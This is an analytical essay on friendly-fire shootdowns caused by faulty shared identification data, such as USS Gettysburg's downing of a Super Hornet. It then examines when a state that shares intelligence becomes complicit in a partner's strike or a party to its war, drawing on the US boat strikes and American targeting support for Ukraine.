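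Ships can recognise a returning jet as friendly because it reports its position and identity over Link 16, it answers IFF queries, and other ships and aircraft track it. That night most of these were working badly. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. GMT until just after 9 p.m., a little over two hours before the shots. The cruiser's IFF was also unreliable. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators on stale IFF video and replies that did not match CEC, the measurement-sharing network. Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that its helicopter could land, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft had problems.

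New console operators had taken over while the jets were returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that they did not know the IFF was faulty. Observers on the ship also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. So when the jets appeared as "unknown", the lack of a friendly label looked like evidence that they were hostile. The crew identified them as anti-ship cruise missiles, and the captain decided to shoot.

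At 11.25 p.m. GMT, a military lawyer with the strike group noticed friendly markings on what the crew had taken for a missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), investigators found that the strike group's admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet, and that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the accident.

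Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrote that his team could not help him regain an understanding of the situation. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that they also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people did not speak up firmly enough. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the group.

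The press release omits the equipment faults, which makes the accident look more like entirely human error than it was. The investigators listed deficient IFF and a problem with the position messages that aircraft send over Link 16. A Navy official told The War Zone that the IFF fault was not confined to cruisers, and another said the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

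Before the report came out, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote an unofficial account, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* (Station HYPO). He writes that an operator on Gettysburg received a friendly IFF reply before the helicopter landed, but that someone labelled the jet as a missile when the radar picked it up again. He adds that the missile system automatically queries a target before firing and blocks the shot if it gets a valid encrypted reply, but that software faults were delaying such replies. If he is right, this safeguard depended on the same equipment whose failure made it necessary. The published findings support the general picture of faulty IFF and Link 16, but not each of these details.

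### Kuwait, 2026

On 2 March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It added that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident and that the cause was under investigation.

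The statement doesn't name the weapon. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was believed to be responsible. Central Command declined to comment. Neither source establishes what the Kuwaiti operators or pilots saw, whether they had American tracks, whether the F-15Es answered IFF queries or who approved the shots. The case shows that allies fighting in the same airspace can still shoot each other down, but there isn't yet enough evidence to blame either the shared data or a failure to share it.

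### Four kinds of failure

The table sorts the three best-documented accidents by what went wrong.

| Kind of failure | Vincennes | Tornado | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong identity on a correct position | Airliner labelled as an F-14 | Jet classified as an anti-radiation missile | Jets identified as anti-ship missiles |
| False track | None found | None found | Some IFF tracks were faulty, with no reported link to the shots |
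| Missing link to the shared picture | Sides did not pass on its assessment | No direct link to headquarters, and one set of IFF codes missing | Faults in Link 16 and IFF |
| Too little time to question the display | Under a minute for the final decision | About a minute | Investigators thought others had enough time |

In all three cases the missiles went where the crews aimed them, at real aircraft in the measured positions, so more accurate radar would not have helped. Showing the evidence for each identification would have been more useful. For Vincennes, that evidence was one IFF reply, about four minutes old when the ship fired, received by equipment set to query the area around an airfield. B's officer needs the same kind of information about the launcher.

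False tracks need a different remedy. If the usual account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is right, there was no missile, so an IFF reply or flight timetable could not have identified it. The firing crew would have needed to check whether another sensor, using its own measurements, also detected a missile.

A communication link can be missing even when the equipment works. Vincennes warned Flight 655 on the military and international distress frequencies but, according to Cox, not on the air traffic control frequencies, and the pilot was talking to controllers for much of the flight. The Navy already knew that ships and controllers could unintentionally work against each other. Less than a month earlier, USS Halyburton had challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The aircraft turned as the ship directed and had a near miss with another airliner.

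Earlier detection can give a crew more time, and Crowe counted this among the main advantages of Aegis. But Vincennes was so close to the airfield that its long-range radar could not add much time. After the accident, Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which the captain could then have checked at a glance.

### Whether a human decision helped

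Having a person decide whether to fire did not prevent any of the three well-documented accidents. On Vincennes it delayed the shot by at most two minutes. Rogers could have fired at 20 miles but waited, and the new information that arrived in that time was wrong. The admiral's agreement added little protection because it rested on the same F-14 label.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less evidence than Gettysburg's captain. Their training had taught them to trust the system's classification, and their only other check was an IFF query that a broken transponder could not answer. Investigators thought the evidence available to Gettysburg's captain was enough to show that the shot was wrong, but nobody pressed it on him forcefully enough or overruled him.

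These accidents can't show how often human approval works, because a correct refusal to fire rarely leads to an inquiry. Gettysburg targeted a third Super Hornet that night but did not fire at it, and Air Force Times does not explain why. Carlson's judgement on Sides is the clearest sign that a person can avoid being misled by a shared label, though Sides was not in a gun battle. He used evidence from the ship's own sensors that did not depend on the label. An officer who sees only the track and the label software gave it can approve the strike, but has very little to check it against.

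### When more sharing would have helped

If Cox is right about the track numbers, the link between Vincennes and Sides created an error that neither ship would have made alone. But too little communication may also have contributed to this shooting and the other two. Sides was following the same aircraft on its own radar, and one radio message with Carlson's assessment might have been enough to stop Vincennes from firing. The board that investigated the Tornado's loss put part of the blame on the battery's isolation. On Gettysburg, a working exchange of positions and IFF replies would probably have identified the jets as friendly before the crew had to guess.

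In two of the three cases the stronger complaint is that too little was shared, and in the third it is that labels were shared without the reasons for them or the doubts about them. Shared data may also have prevented many accidents, but there is no public count of friendly aircraft that crews spared because Link 16 showed them as friendly. Nobody can therefore estimate from the record of disasters whether networks cause more mistaken shots than they prevent.

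This complicates A's choice to send less. If A cuts its feed to B to avoid helping with strikes, B may also lose reports of friendly aircraft and civilian traffic, or the analyst's later discovery that the supposed launcher is a crane. A could forbid B to use A's sightings for attacks and still send anything that gives B a reason not to fire. B's software would then have to accept A's data as grounds for stopping a strike but not for starting one.

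## When is a state that shares intelligence responsible for the strike?

A state that only shares intelligence can break international law if its partner uses that intelligence in an unlawful strike. Lawyers call this complicity. The general rule is Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which covers states that help another state commit an unlawful act. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed the Articles in 2001. They aren't a treaty, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) accepted Article 16 as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Milanovic (2021) notes in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law* that no state has formally opposed the rule since 2001, although the state practice behind it was patchy.

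A state that shares intelligence can be complicit only if its partner acts unlawfully. If B obeys the law of war when it destroys the launcher, A is not complicit, even if B ignored A's request to ask first. If A gives its use authorisation for a strike that turns out to be unlawful, that authorisation may count against A, because it shows that an official in A knew about the strike and agreed to it.

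### What Article 16 requires

Aid can take almost any form, but in the Commission's view a failure to act doesn't count. Sending B the image of the launcher is aid. If A later learns that the vehicle is a crane and doesn't tell B, the silence alone isn't aid, though it may breach some other duty.

The aid must also contribute significantly to the unlawful act. It need not be essential, so A can't defend itself by showing that B would have found the target anyway. A radar track that guides B's missile would clearly be enough. A rough sighting that sent B's drone to the right street would probably be enough too, even if every coordinate in the final attack came from the drone. The link is probably too weak if A's help only frees B's resources, for example if A's satellite watches a quiet border so that B can send its drones elsewhere.

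The same obligation must bind both states, although it can come from different treaties. This condition rarely matters in the most serious cases, because customary law forbids every state from attacking civilians. It can matter when the obligation concerns weapons. If B has joined a treaty that bans cluster munitions and A hasn't, A is not responsible under Article 16 for helping B to break the ban.

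Finally, A must have known what it was helping with. Most of the legal argument is about this condition.

A state that meets all these conditions is responsible for helping, not for the strike itself. This can affect how much compensation it owes.

### Knowledge or intent

Under Article 16, a state is responsible for helping another only if it acts "with knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act". The Commission's official commentary adds that the state must give the aid "with a view to facilitating the commission of that act". Suppose state A knows that state B uses A's images to bomb hospitals, but sends them because it wants B to win the war. A is responsible under the text alone, but not under a strict reading of the commentary, because bombing hospitals is not A's aim.

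Those who favour a knowledge test point out that the Commission examines the text of its articles more closely than the commentary. They also argue that an official who knowingly helps with a war crime can be guilty of complicity under customary international criminal law, so it would be odd if the official's state bore no responsibility. When the United States proposed a purpose test in the Arms Trade Treaty negotiations, Mexico objected that the test would have no effect, because no government would ever accept internally that its purpose was to facilitate international crimes.

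Those who favour requiring intent reply that Article 16 covers every international obligation, including ordinary trade rules, whereas criminal law protects a few especially important interests. They also say that states constantly help partners with poor records and would never have accepted a rule that made most of this help unlawful.

Experts and government lawyers who met at the University of Nottingham in 2018 disagreed about whether intent is a workable test for a state's complicity. Horvath and Mackenzie-Gray Scott, in *Workshop on Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations*, record one participant saying that intent is impossible to prove and another saying that it is easier to grasp than knowledge. Another doubted that the rule on complicity was useful at all, and argued that no state had ever been held responsible for complicity.

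The ICJ has also left open whether complicity requires intent, treating awareness as the minimum. In its 2007 judgment on Srebrenica, the court found that Serbia's aid had helped the Bosnian Serb forces who committed the genocide. But it did not find Serbia complicit, because the evidence did not show that the Serbian authorities were clearly aware that genocide was about to happen. The court did hold Serbia responsible for breaching its separate duty to prevent genocide, which applies once a state knows, or should know, of a serious risk.

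### Three forms of fault

Milanovic thinks the choice between knowledge and intent is false, because lawyers in many countries already treat a result as intended if the person foresaw it with practical certainty. Someone who blows up an aircraft to kill one passenger also intends, in this sense, to kill the others, even if they regret those deaths. Article 16 could therefore require intent and still cover a state that knows exactly what its partner will do.

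The table applies this reading to a case in which A gives B the location of a journalist and B unlawfully kills the journalist.

| A's state of mind | Example | Responsible under Article 16? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | A hopes that B will kill the journalist, though it doubts that B will | Yes |
| Indirect intent | A wants an arrest, but is practically certain that B will use the location to kill | Yes |
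| Wilful blindness | A's officials refuse to open B's reports because they would show what B does with locations | Yes |
| Awareness of a risk | A thinks there is a one-in-three chance that B will kill the journalist | No, but perhaps under other rules |
| Negligence | A never thought to ask what B does with locations | No |

For indirect intent, A must be practically certain both that B will commit the unlawful act and that B will use A's help to do it. When that help is intelligence, the second often follows from the first, because B can't unlearn a location and will almost inevitably use it if it is relevant to B's plans.

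No exact percentage defines practical certainty. Milanovic is comfortable saying that a state "knows" something when its officials are 95 per cent sure, but asks whether 90 or 75 per cent would be enough. He suspects that judges would be more willing to find knowledge when the crime is worse.

A's officials are wilfully blind only if they deliberately avoided facts that would have made them certain. Some scholars want a broader rule that covers whatever a state should have known, but the Commission considered that idea and did not adopt it. A court can still infer from the circumstances what officials knew. In 1949, for example, the ICJ concluded that Albania must have known about mines in its waters because it kept a close watch on those waters.

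A mistake about the law is no defence. If A knows all the facts of B's strike but wrongly believes such strikes are lawful, its responsibility is the same as if it had understood the law.

Milanovic is arguing for how states and courts should read Article 16, not reporting what states have already accepted, so a government could reject this reading without contradicting settled authority. If near-certainty counts as intent, the two camps disagree much less about a state that knows exactly what its partner is doing. But on this reading, Article 16 does not cover the more common case, in which a state sees a risk and shares intelligence anyway.

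### Lower standards for grave violations

Two other bodies of law may apply to a state that takes a risk in sharing intelligence. One is humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, which governs how parties to a war fight. In Common Article 1, the first article of all four Geneva Conventions, states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect for" the conventions. How far this binds a state outside the war is disputed. The International Committee of the Red Cross believes that such a state must use its influence to stop violations by others. Critics answer that neither the drafting history nor state practice supports so broad a duty.

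Complicity depends on a narrower and far less disputed duty not to help others violate the conventions. The ICJ relied on this duty in 1986 when it found against the United States for giving rebels in Nicaragua a manual that encouraged violations. Verity Robson, whom Milanovic cites, disputes even this duty, arguing that Article 16 is the only relevant complicity rule.

Neither the conventions nor the ICJ has settled what a state must know to breach this duty. Milanovic proposes a sliding scale. For minor rules, such as a prisoner of war's right to play sports, the standard would be the same as in Article 16. For a serious violation, such as a deliberate attack on civilians, it would be enough that A knew of a risk and went ahead. The risk would certainly be high enough if the violation were more likely than not, and a lower but still substantial risk might also be enough.

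The Arms Trade Treaty has two levels of this kind. A state may not export weapons if it knows that the buyer would use them for war crimes, or if it finds an "overriding risk" that they would contribute to serious violations. But the treaty does not cover intelligence, and a state that exports despite such knowledge or such a finding breaks it even if the buyer never misuses the weapons. Under Milanovic's proposal, A would break the law only if B went on to commit the violation with A's help.

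Human rights law may contain a similar standard. From 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held North Macedonia, Poland, Lithuania and Romania responsible for helping the CIA to seize or secretly hold terrorism suspects, and in several of the cases it used the word "complicity". But these states all helped on their own territory. It is less clear that human rights treaties protect someone abroad from the effects of shared intelligence. In 2004 Britain shared information about Abdel Hakim Belhaj, a Libyan opposition figure, who was then taken to Libya and tortured. The British government later apologised and admitted it should have done more to reduce the risk, but did not accept legal liability.

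### The boat strikes

In September 2025 the United States began attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs in the Caribbean and later the eastern Pacific. Britain had helped the US find such boats for years, using intelligence assets in its Caribbean territories. The US Coast Guard then stopped and boarded the boats, detained the crews and seized the drugs, according to a CNN report in the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*. Once the attacks began, the US could use the same information about a boat's position to guide a missile, so British intelligence could contribute to a killing instead of an arrest even if Britain changed nothing about what it sent.

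Four partners restricted what they shared, in different ways. *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said Britain stopped sending the US intelligence about suspected drug boats because it believed the attacks were illegal and did not want to be complicit. The government has not confirmed this, and a spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that it does not comment on intelligence matters (*UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes*, 2025). The prime minister's office did not deny the story, according to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes*.

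Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, publicly ordered the security forces to stop sharing intelligence with the US until the boat strikes ended, as Defense News' *Colombia to suspend intelligence sharing with US over boat strikes* (2025) reports. Canada kept cooperating with the US Coast Guard but told the US not to use Canadian information for the strikes. The Netherlands reportedly cut back its sharing because it feared the information might contribute to human rights violations or help Russia, so the boat strikes may not have been its main reason.

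Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the report about Britain "false" without saying why. When Europeans said that the strikes were illegal, he answered that many of the drugs were bound for Europe and that perhaps Europeans should be thanking the US. The US government argues that the strikes are legal because it is in an armed conflict with the cartels and the people on the boats are unlawful combatants.

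*The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*, an essay international lawyers published in Just Security after about 20 strikes and 83 deaths, rejects this. It argues that drug trafficking is not armed violence and that the groups do not appear to have the organised armed forces that an armed conflict with them requires. Without an armed conflict, human rights law applies, and a state may kill only as a last resort against a grave threat to life. The Coast Guard regularly stops such boats without killing anyone, so the essay concludes that the strikes are unlawful killings.

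If that is right, the other requirements of Article 16 are fairly easy to meet. The location of a boat can contribute significantly to its destruction, and the ban on arbitrary killing binds every state involved. According to the essay, no partner that sent the US intelligence about these boats could still claim to lack the knowledge Article 16 requires, because the US had carried out 20 strikes and openly said that there would be more.

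The argument is strong on whether partners knew the US would strike, but whether they knew it would use a particular piece of their intelligence depends more on what they sent. A partner that reports a fast boat's position at sea can hardly doubt how the US might use it, while one that sends a two-year-old file on a smuggler's bank accounts might reasonably doubt that it would lead to a strike. The essay also relies on Milanovic's analysis for what a state must know, so it is less independent than it may seem. If the US were right that it is in an armed conflict, some of the strikes might be lawful, which would remove the basis for complicity in them. A partner that shared intelligence while honestly but mistakenly believing the US was right would still be responsible.

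Just Security doubts that American assurances would reduce the legal risk enough. That makes Canada's approach riskier than Britain's, because Canada relies on the US to keep Canadian information from the people who plan the strikes.

The strikes continued in 2026. On 16 February the US destroyed three boats and killed eleven people. U.S. Southern Command's *Lethal Kinetic Strikes, Feb. 16, 2026* (2026) justifies the attacks by saying "intelligence" had confirmed what the boats were doing, but doesn't specify whose intelligence it was. A strike on 30 November killed six more people. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) counts it as the 73rd that the US has disclosed and cites an Associated Press total of at least 246 deaths. If a partner could no longer claim ignorance after 20 strikes, one that shares boat locations now has even less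 excuse. But outsiders still can't tell whether a given partner's intelligence contributed to a given strike.

Britain's connection to the US forces in the region went beyond intelligence. According to *UK military personnel served on US warships in Caribbean during strikes*, by the British charity Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), the Ministry of Defence (2026) confirmed that Royal Navy personnel had served on US Navy ships in the Caribbean during the campaign. The ministry was responding to a freedom-of-information request about September to December 2025. This does not show that the personnel took part in any strike. But some of the experts at Nottingham worried that a state whose staff play an integral part in an operation could be responsible for the unlawful act itself, not just for helping.

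### When nobody decides to share

In the boat example, an official could at least look at each tip before sending it. Suppose instead that in January A connects its satellite system to B's network, and from then on software reports every vehicle it detects to B, without anyone in A deciding to help with any particular strike.

Article 16 could still apply, because officials in A opened the feed and can close it, and sending the data is still A's act even if it happens automatically. It is hard to establish who in A knew what, and when. Whether the feed would also make A a party to B's war is a separate question.

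In Milanovic's view, a state knows something only if a person acting for it does. A therefore doesn't know of an unlawful strike just because a report of it is stored on a server in A. Horvath and Mackenzie-Gray Scott record a similar view from the workshop, that "mere receipt" of information is not enough and someone has to assess it. Suppose that in March an analyst in A reads convincing evidence that B is using the feed to bomb markets, and tells the officials who control the feed. A would probably not be responsible under Article 16 for help it gave in January and February. If the officials choose to leave the feed on, A can be responsible for strikes that it assists from then on.

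The case is harder if the analyst tells nobody. An official's rank doesn't matter in principle, but the law is mainly concerned with the people who decide to share. If one office reads the strike reports and another runs the feed, A may have all the facts even though no single person knows enough to be at fault. Automation makes this more likely because it removes the official who would otherwise look at each image before sending it.

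A also does not have to foresee the particular strike. Milanovic quotes an international criminal tribunal's view that an accomplice need not know the place, time or number of the crimes, and concludes that knowing their general type is enough. A known pattern of use can therefore be enough. Such a pattern built up in Britain's intelligence sharing after 2001. A parliamentary committee found 232 cases in which British personnel kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected that a detainee was being mistreated, or, in the committee's view, should have suspected it. Milanovic accepts that officials may have been genuinely unsure in the early cases, but not once the pattern was clear.

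What counts as a pattern is less obvious in a war where most strikes are lawful. Suppose, using invented figures, that B uses A's feed in 300 strikes and one strike in 100 is unlawful. Before each strike, A can be 99 per cent sure that it will be lawful. But A should expect about three unlawful strikes overall, and if the strikes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 95 per cent. A is then practically certain that its feed will help with some unlawful strike, but not that any particular strike it helps with will be unlawful.

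It seems more sensible to ask why B's unlawful strikes happen than to ask only whether A was certain that some strikes, or a particular strike, would be unlawful. If certainty about some strikes were enough, almost any state that supported a large war would be complicit. If A had to be certain about a particular strike, a state with an automatic feed would almost never be complicit. A can infer little about how B will use the next sighting from three unrelated failures by different officers. But if all three happened because B's software marks every van near the front as a military vehicle, and B's officers approve whatever it marks, A knows how B will treat the next van. The boat strikes are a simpler case because, if the critics are right, every one of them was unlawful.

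How A designs the feed also affects what it can know. If A's officials choose not to record how B uses the data because they fear what they would find, that may be wilful blindness. If they never thought of keeping a record, that is at most negligence, which Article 16 does not cover. The system would look the same in either case, so a court would need emails or minutes that explained why no record was kept. Without a record of B's use, it may also be impossible to show that A's sighting contributed to the strike once B's software has merged it with other data.

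### The Ramstein ruling

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar standing link in July 2025. A satellite relay station at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, passed signals between drone crews in the United States and their aircraft over Yemen. Two Yemeni men whose relatives had died in a US drone strike in 2012 argued that Germany had to do more to ensure that the use of Ramstein complied with international law. Germany did not choose the targets or decide on individual strikes.

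The court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad in such a situation, but only if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of the international law that protects life. The complaint failed on the second condition because the judges considered the American criteria for choosing targets at least legally defensible. They did not decide whether the relay was a sufficient connection.

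The case was about a duty to protect under the German constitution, not complicity under Article 16, and the ruling binds only German authorities. Ramstein also relayed American data, whereas A would contribute more directly by sending its own intelligence. But the second condition suggests how judges might deal with 300 strikes. Three unrelated violations would probably not be systematic, but a policy of attacking people whom the law protects would be. The court considered the danger from the operations as a whole and did not treat the lack of a decision on each strike as decisive.

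### The cost of a strict rule

The main argument against a stricter standard is that it would stop states from sharing intelligence that saves lives. This is partly why Milanovic's proposed reading of Article 16 leaves out risk and negligence. Almost any help can be misused, so a state that was liable for every risk it noticed would share very little. Iraqi and Kurdish forces, for example, needed foreign intelligence to defeat the Islamic State group. Some of them may have tortured prisoners it helped them capture, but cutting them off might have prolonged the war.

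British policy has allowed such trade-offs. A 2019 defence ministry document barred sharing where there was a risk of this kind unless ministers agreed that the benefits justified "accepting the risk and the legal consequences that may follow". Milanovic doubts that the law itself allows much balancing of this kind. A state would normally still be responsible if the risk turned into a grave violation, even if its ministers had decided that the benefits were worth it.

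The objection is strongest against a rule that would make states liable for negligence under all of international law, and weaker against one that covers only serious violations and requires officials to have known of a substantial risk. A state can also restrict one use, or one kind of data, without ending all cooperation. Britain reportedly stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats but continued to share other intelligence. According to Just Security, Mexico took another approach. It opposed the strikes and agreed with the US that the Mexican navy would intercept boats near the two countries' coasts.

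## When does supplying targeting data make a state part of the fighting?

A state that takes part in an armed conflict becomes a party to it. Becoming a party is separate from complicity under Article 16. If B is defending itself against an invasion and hits only lawful targets, A isn't complicit, but it may still have become a party to the conflict.

Joining a war isn't unlawful in itself. *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law* (Wentker, Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne, 2024), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, explains that the legality depends mainly on whether the UN Security Council has authorised the force and whether the state is acting in self-defence, which can include defending another state.

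If A becomes a party to the conflict, the law of war binds it there. That law also lets B's enemy attack A's forces and military sites, perhaps including the ground station that receives A's satellite images. But the enemy can't make A a party just by calling it one, and if the enemy started the war unlawfully, attacking A would still break the separate ban on aggression.

### Tests for states

No treaty defines what makes a supporting state a party, so scholars have inferred it from the rest of the law and from state practice. Wentker and colleagues arrive at two conditions. First, A's conduct must relate directly to the hostilities, which they understand as acts intended to harm the enemy. Closeness to the fighting in place and time is relevant, as are the scale and nature of the help, but none of these factors is decisive. Second, A must coordinate with B to some degree against the same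 enemy, because otherwise A would be fighting a separate war. A joint headquarters would be good evidence of coordination but isn't required.

If A sends B the launcher's coordinates so that B's battery can fire in the next ten minutes, A probably meets both conditions. A loan to B's treasury has a much weaker link to any attack, though it may do more for the war effort.

A's help also doesn't have to amount to a war on its own. Passing targeting intelligence for one air strike might not be enough to start an armed conflict between A and B's enemy, but Wentker and colleagues argue that the same act can form part of the hostilities once B and its enemy are already fighting.

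Marchant's *Intelligence Sharing and Ukraine* quotes the view of Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, that a state could become a party to a conflict if it deliberately shares intelligence that makes "a material and integral contribution" to particular attacks, or to defending against them. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium*, Schmitt cites an official's account of Russian strikes "cratering empty fields" where Ukraine's air defences had been before American warnings helped Ukraine to move them. Those warnings were purely defensive, but they might still meet Schmitt's test because it includes defence.

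The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) developed its support-based approach for foreign intervention in civil wars and other conflicts that involve armed groups. Its main effect, according to van Steenberghe and Lesaffre in *The ICRC's 'support-based approach'*, is that the intervening state becomes a party even if its own fighting would be too limited to count as an armed conflict. The state must have officially decided to support one side, and its actions must relate to the conduct of hostilities. Help can count if it directly affects the enemy's ability to fight, but not if it only builds up the partner's forces over time. Applying this approach to A and B is an analogy, because a war between states requires little or no minimum level of violence.

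According to *If it ain't broke, don't fix it* (2026), an essay on the ICRC's blog, the organisation's 2025 commentary identifies coordination in a coalition by a coordination structure, shared operational tasks, common procedures or rules of engagement, simultaneous attacks and joint operations. A shared ideology isn't enough. The essay reports very little legal precedent for this test, which again concerns conflicts involving armed groups.

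State practice doesn't settle when support makes a state a party to a war. In 2003 the United States treated Kuwait and Qatar as parties to the war against Iraq partly because they let American forces attack from their territory, although neither had used force. Germany and Italy also let the coalition use their territory, but other states didn't consider them parties. Distance from the fighting may explain some of the difference, but it is a poor guide for intelligence sharing, since an analyst on another continent can help aim a shell.

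Orakhelashvili, in *Legal arguments and political cost*, doubts that the law of armed conflict alone can answer these questions. He asks whether Russia would be entitled to attack German military objects if Germany sent Ukraine long-range missiles. The tests for party status could show which rules would govern fighting between Germany and Russia, but they couldn't show that Russia had a right to start it.

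### The rule for individuals

The law asks a similar question about people. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on this rule sets three conditions:

- The act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among protected people and objects.
- The act causes this harm directly, either by itself or as an integral part of a coordinated operation.
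- The person means the act to support one side and harm the other.

The guidance gives sending tactical intelligence to attacking forces as an example of such an integral part. A civilian analyst who sends B the launcher's coordinates for a specific attack therefore probably takes a direct part in hostilities, even though someone else fires. Writing a study of the enemy's launcher factories isn't direct participation. The American military's law of war manual makes a similar distinction, and counts civilians who relay information for immediate use in an air strike or mortar attack as direct participants.

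Applying this rule to states can give different results from Schmitt's test, although both look at particular attacks. Civilians regain protection when they stop participating, whereas members of a party's armed forces can be attacked even when they are asleep. And if an analyst in A sent the coordinates secretly, against orders, the analyst might be participating directly even though A had made no official decision to support B.

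### What neutrality law adds

Neutrality law governs relations between states at war and states that stay out. It traditionally requires neutral states not to help either side and to treat both impartially. *Neutrality and Inter-State Intelligence Sharing During International Armed Conflict* (Coventry, 2024), a thesis by a British Army lawyer, applies these duties to intelligence. Under strict neutrality, a state may not send military intelligence to either side, even to the victim of an invasion.

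Under qualified neutrality, A may help a victim of aggression. Coventry favours this view because strict neutrality doesn't fit a legal order that has banned aggression since 1945, and because states have rarely followed it when sharing intelligence. Nearly everyone accepts that the Security Council can override neutral duties. Cases like Ukraine are harder because Russia can veto any such decision, so other states have to judge for themselves who the aggressor is. The UN General Assembly has identified Russia as the aggressor, which makes that judgement easier to defend.

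Breaking neutrality law doesn't make a state a party to the war. Wentker and colleagues note that the law was meant to contain wars, and that it would spread them if every violator became a party. They say the same about breaches of the rules on complicity. State A could therefore break its duties as a neutral by sending State B a weekly report without becoming a party.

### Coordinates from Wiesbaden

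American support for Ukraine is the best-documented recent case. According to Coventry, the United States was slow to share intelligence at first after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, apparently because officials feared becoming a party to the conflict. The sharing soon sped up. American officials uploaded intelligence to a portal, and Ukraine could receive details of Russian positions within 30 minutes to an hour of the Americans getting them.

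The centre of this work was a US Army base in Wiesbaden, Germany. Deccan Herald's *Key takeaways from United States’ secret military partnership with Ukraine*, a summary of a March 2025 New York Times investigation, describes the routine. Each morning, American and Ukrainian officers agreed on priorities, such as Russian units, equipment or infrastructure. American and allied intelligence officers then searched for them in satellite images, radio emissions and intercepted messages. An American unit called Task Force Dragon gave the Ukrainians the coordinates to fire at. Officials worried that the word "targets" would be too provocative, so they said "points of interest" instead.

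*Die geheime Geschichte der amerikanischen Beteiligung am Ukraine-Krieg* (Entous, 2025), a German version of the full investigation, adds that the Ukrainians saw lists of coordinates sorted by priority, without an explanation of how the Americans had found them. This protected American sources but left Ukrainian officers in much the same position as B's officer, with a precise location and little evidence to check.

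American supervision was closest for HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher that fires satellite-guided rockets up to about 50 miles. In the war's first year, Task Force Dragon vetted and oversaw nearly every HIMARS strike, according to Deccan Herald. Entous reports that American officers reviewed target lists and advised where to place the launchers and when to fire. The crews also needed an electronic key card that the Americans could switch off. In February 2023, Ukrainian officials said they almost never fired HIMARS without detailed coordinates from American personnel elsewhere in Europe.

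This supervision gave the United States a use authorisation for each strike and something close to a veto over the weapon. It presumably reduced the risk of a strike that would widen the war. But it also tied American officers to particular attacks, and the tests for party status are based on that kind of link. A provider that sends data without asking how it will be used has less control over what happens, but on this point it has a better argument that it isn't taking part in the fighting.

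Entous reports that Washington barred Task Force Dragon from sharing the whereabouts of Russia's most senior military leaders, such as the chief of the general staff, and of individual Russians generally. This limit was hard to enforce because Ukraine could combine American data on mobile headquarters with its own intercepts to locate senior officers, and it did so.

Other limits were geographical, and the Biden administration kept moving them. The table follows Deccan Herald.

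| Early limit | How it changed |
|---|---|
| No American troops in Ukraine | About a dozen military advisers went to Kyiv, later about three dozen, and some could visit command posts nearer the front |
| The US Navy could help to target warships only outside Crimea's territorial waters | The CIA could support operations inside those waters, and in autumn 2022 helped drones to hit ships at Sevastopol; in January 2024 officers in Wiesbaden helped plan attacks on about 100 targets across Crimea |
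| No coordinates for targets inside Russia | In spring 2024 Wiesbaden could supply them within an "ops box" across Ukraine's northern border, which later grew |
| No CIA intelligence on targets inside Russia | The CIA could ask for exceptions, or "variances", and got one for a munitions depot at Toropets, 290 miles from the border, which drones hit in September 2024 |

None of these lines matches a legal test. A strike on a Russian depot in occupied Ukraine needs the same kind of help as a strike on a similar depot in Russia, and Russia is the enemy in both cases. The border mattered because the administration feared how Russia would react.

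### The pause in 2025 and the arrangements in 2026

In early March 2025, days after President Trump and President Zelenskyy argued in the Oval Office, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and suspended its access to commercial satellite images through an American government portal. Sharing resumed about a week later, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Accounts differed on whether warnings of missile attacks had stopped too.

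The week-long pause is awkward for the legal tests, because if the coordinates had made the United States a party to the war, it may have stopped being one when the pause began and become one again when it ended. It seems more natural to say that a short break doesn't end a state's participation, but then someone has to decide how long a break must be to end it.

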